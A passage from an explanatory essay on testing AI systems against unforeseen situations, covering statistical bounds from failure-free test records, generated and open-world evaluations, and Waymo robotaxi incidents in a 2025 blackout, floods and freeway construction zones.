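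AGNI kept an altered task only if the original solution no longer worked and GPT-5.5 solved the new version at least once. This excludes harmless surprises and those GPT-5.5 never overcame, so the average of 53 percent does not estimate how often agents would cope with surprises in general. Singh and colleagues say their results do not show that agents adapt reliably to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended use.

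### What a clean record proves

SAIL-ON's firewall hid the novelties from the agents' builders, but the builders knew the games. The second Monopoly agent could work out the new jail fine because its rules already included a jail fine. HYDRA could adjust gravity because gravity was one of its variables. Both agents could already represent the change and needed only a new value. In the hospital, this is like finding that a new thermometer reads half a degree too high. The 41st disease is more like a new class, and the first Monopoly agent did worst on hard new classes.

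The programme also included novelties other than changed numbers. For instance, Thai and colleagues' agent could add an unfamiliar action to its rules and learn when the action was possible and what it did. But the agent already represented the world in terms of actions, conditions and effects. The games also made adapting easier, because the novelty usually remained for many more games and a lost game did no lasting harm.

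Suppose that a component has passed *n* independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, one can rule out any failure rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A component that has handled 300 surprises without failing therefore probably fails on no more than 1 percent of such surprises. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 surprises without a failure.

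The tests have to be independent, so repeating a surprise does not count as another test. Thai and colleagues' agent detected every action and interaction novelty over hundreds of tournaments, but there were only a little over 20 different novelties of each type. So *n* is slightly more than 40 when estimating whether the agent would detect another novelty of these types, and the limit is about 7 percent.

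The limit also holds only for surprises from the same source as the tests. Suppose that a share *q* of real surprises are of kinds the test source could never produce, and that the component might fail on all of them. The most that a clean record can then support is a failure rate of up to

(1 − q) × 3/n + q.

With 3,000 tests and a *q* of 10 percent, this is about 10.1 percent. A million more tests from the same source would lower it only to about 10 percent. The hospital cannot estimate *q* from the tests. It would need a record of real surprises to check how many of them its test generator might have produced.

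### Widening the source

Generative models can produce many more surprises than a team of people could invent. In February 2026, the driverless-car company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera and lidar data that a car would receive in scenes such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The model can produce situations that Waymo's cars have never faced because Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds and was trained on a much wider range of material than driving records.

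This makes *n* large and probably reduces *q*, but if engineers describe the scenes they want, they will get only surprises they can think of. A generated elephant may also look right but move wrongly, so the car would practise responding to movements real elephants don't make. The results also can't show how often any of these scenes occurs on real roads.

Another way to test how AI systems handle surprises is an open-world evaluation, in which an AI agent carries out a long task in real conditions. People study a few attempts closely instead of having a computer score thousands. CRUX, a research project that began publishing such evaluations in 2026, first asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The test's designers did not control Apple's forms and review process, so the agent could run into obstacles they had not planned.

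These evaluations can reduce *q* considerably, but *n* stays small because each one takes so much work. Ten tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. The tasks may also go smoothly, in which case they provide no evidence about surprises. When something goes wrong, the consequences are real, so someone has to be ready to step in.

Researchers could combine the two approaches, using real tasks to find new kinds of surprise and a generator to produce thousands of variations on each. For every confirmed case of an unlisted disease, the hospital could create further test cases by changing the age, temperature and travel history in the patient's record, although a doctor would have to check that such patients could exist.

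## What happened when driverless cars were given such components?

Driverless cars on city streets encounter surprises that no test designer chose. Waymo, which runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities, says that one model interprets strange scenes, another layer checks the car's plans, and the car can request help from a person. Public records show how this arrangement performed during a blackout, floods and roadworks.

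### How the cars handle unusual scenes

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes driving software with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate and identify objects. The slow part is a vision-language model for rare, novel and complex scenes. Waymo tuned it on driving data but trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, so it can draw on knowledge that driving records lack. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lanes around it may be clear enough to drive through, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

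Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so they only supply "hints". Both parts feed a decoder that predicts how other road users will behave and plans the car's path. Waymo can train all of this as one system, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much weight a hint gets.

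A separate validation layer then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. It has the same job as the monitor in a Simplex architecture, although it uses AI. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the company's earlier post, the decoder that plans the path also produces signals for validating it. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss a hazard that the other parts have missed.

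The car can also send a question to a remote assistant. According to the Czech news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (Centrum.cz), the assistant supplies context and suggestions but never steers. The car therefore defers on a single question and keeps control of the driving.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

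For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The later filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the other cars. Dividing the stops by the signals would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Waymo also notes that without reviewing each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car really needed help.

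The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. A Waymo representative told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company "did not perform well". The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its count of at least 63 retrievals is consistent with the filing.

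The cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, so a dark light was within their model. What was new was that hundreds of cars had to apply the rule within the same few hours. Each car's situation was fairly ordinary, so even a perfect novelty detector inside the car might have detected nothing. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

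In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls such road conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had already recommended emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies.

Waymo has since made two changes directly relevant to the failure. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have that context and send fewer requests. The alert is in effect a novelty detector for the fleet, and it doesn't require any car to detect that its own situation is unusual. But Waymo's description covers only requests about dark signals, so a surge in requests about something else might not trigger it.

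### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote assistant, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars share 40 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together the assistants can answer 80 questions a minute. If each car asks one question for every 20 minutes of driving, the fleet asks about 39 questions a minute and almost no car has to wait for a free assistant.

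Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask once for every 5 minutes of driving. Without any waiting, the fleet would ask about 145 questions a minute, which is far more than the assistants can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest ask only 80 questions a minute. With 800 cars and 80 answers a minute, each car gets an answer once every 10 minutes on average. It spends 5 of those minutes driving and half a minute getting its answer, so the average wait is

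10 − 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 minutes.

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, except that the wait in the second row comes from random bunching of the questions.

| Driving time between questions | Questions a minute | Average wait | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 39 | Almost none | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 76 | About 5 seconds | 45 |
| 8 minutes | 80 | 1.5 minutes | 160 |
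| 5 minutes | 80 | 4.5 minutes | 400 |

Cutting the driving time between questions from 20 minutes to 10 adds about 5 seconds to the wait, but cutting it from 10 minutes to 5 adds almost four and a half minutes and leaves half the fleet stopped in the road. Such a sharp threshold could explain why Waymo's cars coped for five hours and then got into difficulty so quickly.

On an ordinary day, 40 assistants would seem to be enough. If the cars ran into problems independently, they would send about 39 questions a minute, give or take 6, and would exceed 80 by chance less than once a century. That calculation doesn't hold in a blackout, because one event causes problems for all the cars at once. Unexpected problems tend to happen together, so a company that plans its capacity from the average rate of requests will have too little when many cars need help at once.

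Preventing the queue would take about 75 assistants, and about three-quarters of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of questions would be cheaper. If marking the blackout on a map halved the rate of questions from cars, the fleet in the example would go from the last row of the table back to the second. Someone who confirms once that the power is out can spare the assistants from answering hundreds of separate questions about individual lights.

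Real queues can be worse than this one. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause. He also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone has dealt with the first, and software that treats every car as independent may not account for this.

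Smith questions whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. He thinks a car might belong in level 3 if it pauses in a lane where a human driver would not. The theorems about asking for help assume an immediate answer, so they do not cover harm from the wait itself.

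Groups of Waymo cars have got in the way on other occasions. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which had to change its route. Firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars in a corridor for emergency vehicles within 20 minutes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that idled in Fourth of July gridlock until their batteries ran out, and then blocked traffic for hours. Standing still depends on the assumptions that nobody needs the road and that the battery will last, though it seems to need fewer assumptions than any other behaviour.

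California has tightened its rules since the blackout. According to Centrum.cz, rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 are meant to give companies 30 seconds to respond to emergency services and two minutes to get their cars out of an area officials have closed.

### Cars that drove on

In other cases the cars carried on when they should have stopped. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the floodwater washed a car off the road.

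So the car detected the flood but didn't respond adequately. Slowing down is a reasonable fallback for many unknown objects, but it doesn't help much if the car then drives into deep water. According to the filing, a car with this defect might slow but not stop after detecting such a flood on faster roads.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, but did not change how a car reacts to water. By October, the company said it had fixed the problem, Texas Public Radio reports.

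NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two groups of incidents in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says these cars put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

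That wording could mean that the car didn't recognise the zone, or that it did but treated some other hazard as more important. A better detector would address the first problem but might not have helped with the second, which required better judgement about the two hazards. Waymo's remedy addressed both problems by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, making the car slow down when it might be in one, and allowing for more help from remote assistants. Waymo started updating the cars on 16 June and using freeways again on 25 June.

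Two other cases began with a correct reaction. In May, a Waymo car at an intersection recognised a police officer's hand signal to stop, and stopped. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's report on the recall filings, describes what happened next. Crossing traffic hid the officer from the car, and when the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model is for, but interpreting a scene correctly helps only if the rest of the system retains the result.

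In Austin on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query about it to a remote human assistant. Centrum.cz, citing the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the assistant gave wrong information and the car passed the bus. The component for requesting help worked, and the mistake was the assistant's.

Floods, cones, police officers and school buses are ordinary hazards covered in any driving manual, and the software could evidently represent the flooded road. The incidents therefore provide only limited evidence about out-of-model inputs. They are better evidence about the steps after detection, which a component for such inputs would also need.

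Neither recall filing mentions the vision-language model or the validation layer. Both refer only to the driving system as a whole, so they don't show whether either part flagged a problem with the car's plan. In principle, a collision check would accept a path into an empty closed lane. A check against traffic laws could reject the path, but only if some part of the system had detected that the lane was closed.

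### The freeway ban

The incidents continued after the June update. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Tiền Phong attributes them to a failure to correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could go, to make such incidents less likely. Three days later three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones, and the company added more restrictions.

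Two of the November incidents led California to act. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and on 6 November a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Rivers adds that this car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city that had them.

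CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. It will lift the freeway ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations. The burden of proof is therefore on the company, but the next closure may differ from those its engineers have prepared for.

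On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had completed its fix for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on one for closed lanes. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the second fix was still missing. Federal investigators were also asking why most of the recorded violations around school buses had happened after a software update meant to prevent them.

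The interim remedy for closed lanes, as for floods in April, was to keep the cars away. This is the simplest fallback, and it works even if the car recognises nothing. However, the company loses its freeway service, and the remedy protects only against dangers that people have already identified.

Waymo's cars have made two opposite errors in floods. In April one drove into deep water, and after the first recall another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that instead stopped in flooded streets during heavy rain on 18 November. One stopped on a crosswalk, so other drivers had to go round it, and Waymo paused its service in the city. To avoid both errors, a car needs a more skilful response, such as turning round before it reaches the water or finding a place to stop outside the traffic.

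### The crash record

Waymo's cars have a good safety record despite these failures. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the company's figures: 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road.

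An average like this mostly reflects ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all the miles. A car that never gets tired or drunk could crash far less often than people do and still handle a flood worse than they would. The average also leaves out harm other than crashes, such as blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The figures also don't measure how much the special components contribute. To find out, Waymo would have to compare its cars with and without each component, as Thai and colleagues did with their Monopoly agent. Doing this with passengers on public roads would be irresponsible, but the company could do it in its simulator and publish the results.

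Waymo also points out that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a collision or an injury. This is only somewhat reassuring, because by the formula for a clean record, 11 incidents without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about 24 percent. The calculation also assumes that the incidents were independent, and those involving the three cars on 9 November probably were not.

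The San Francisco mayor's office thinks robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The city now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.
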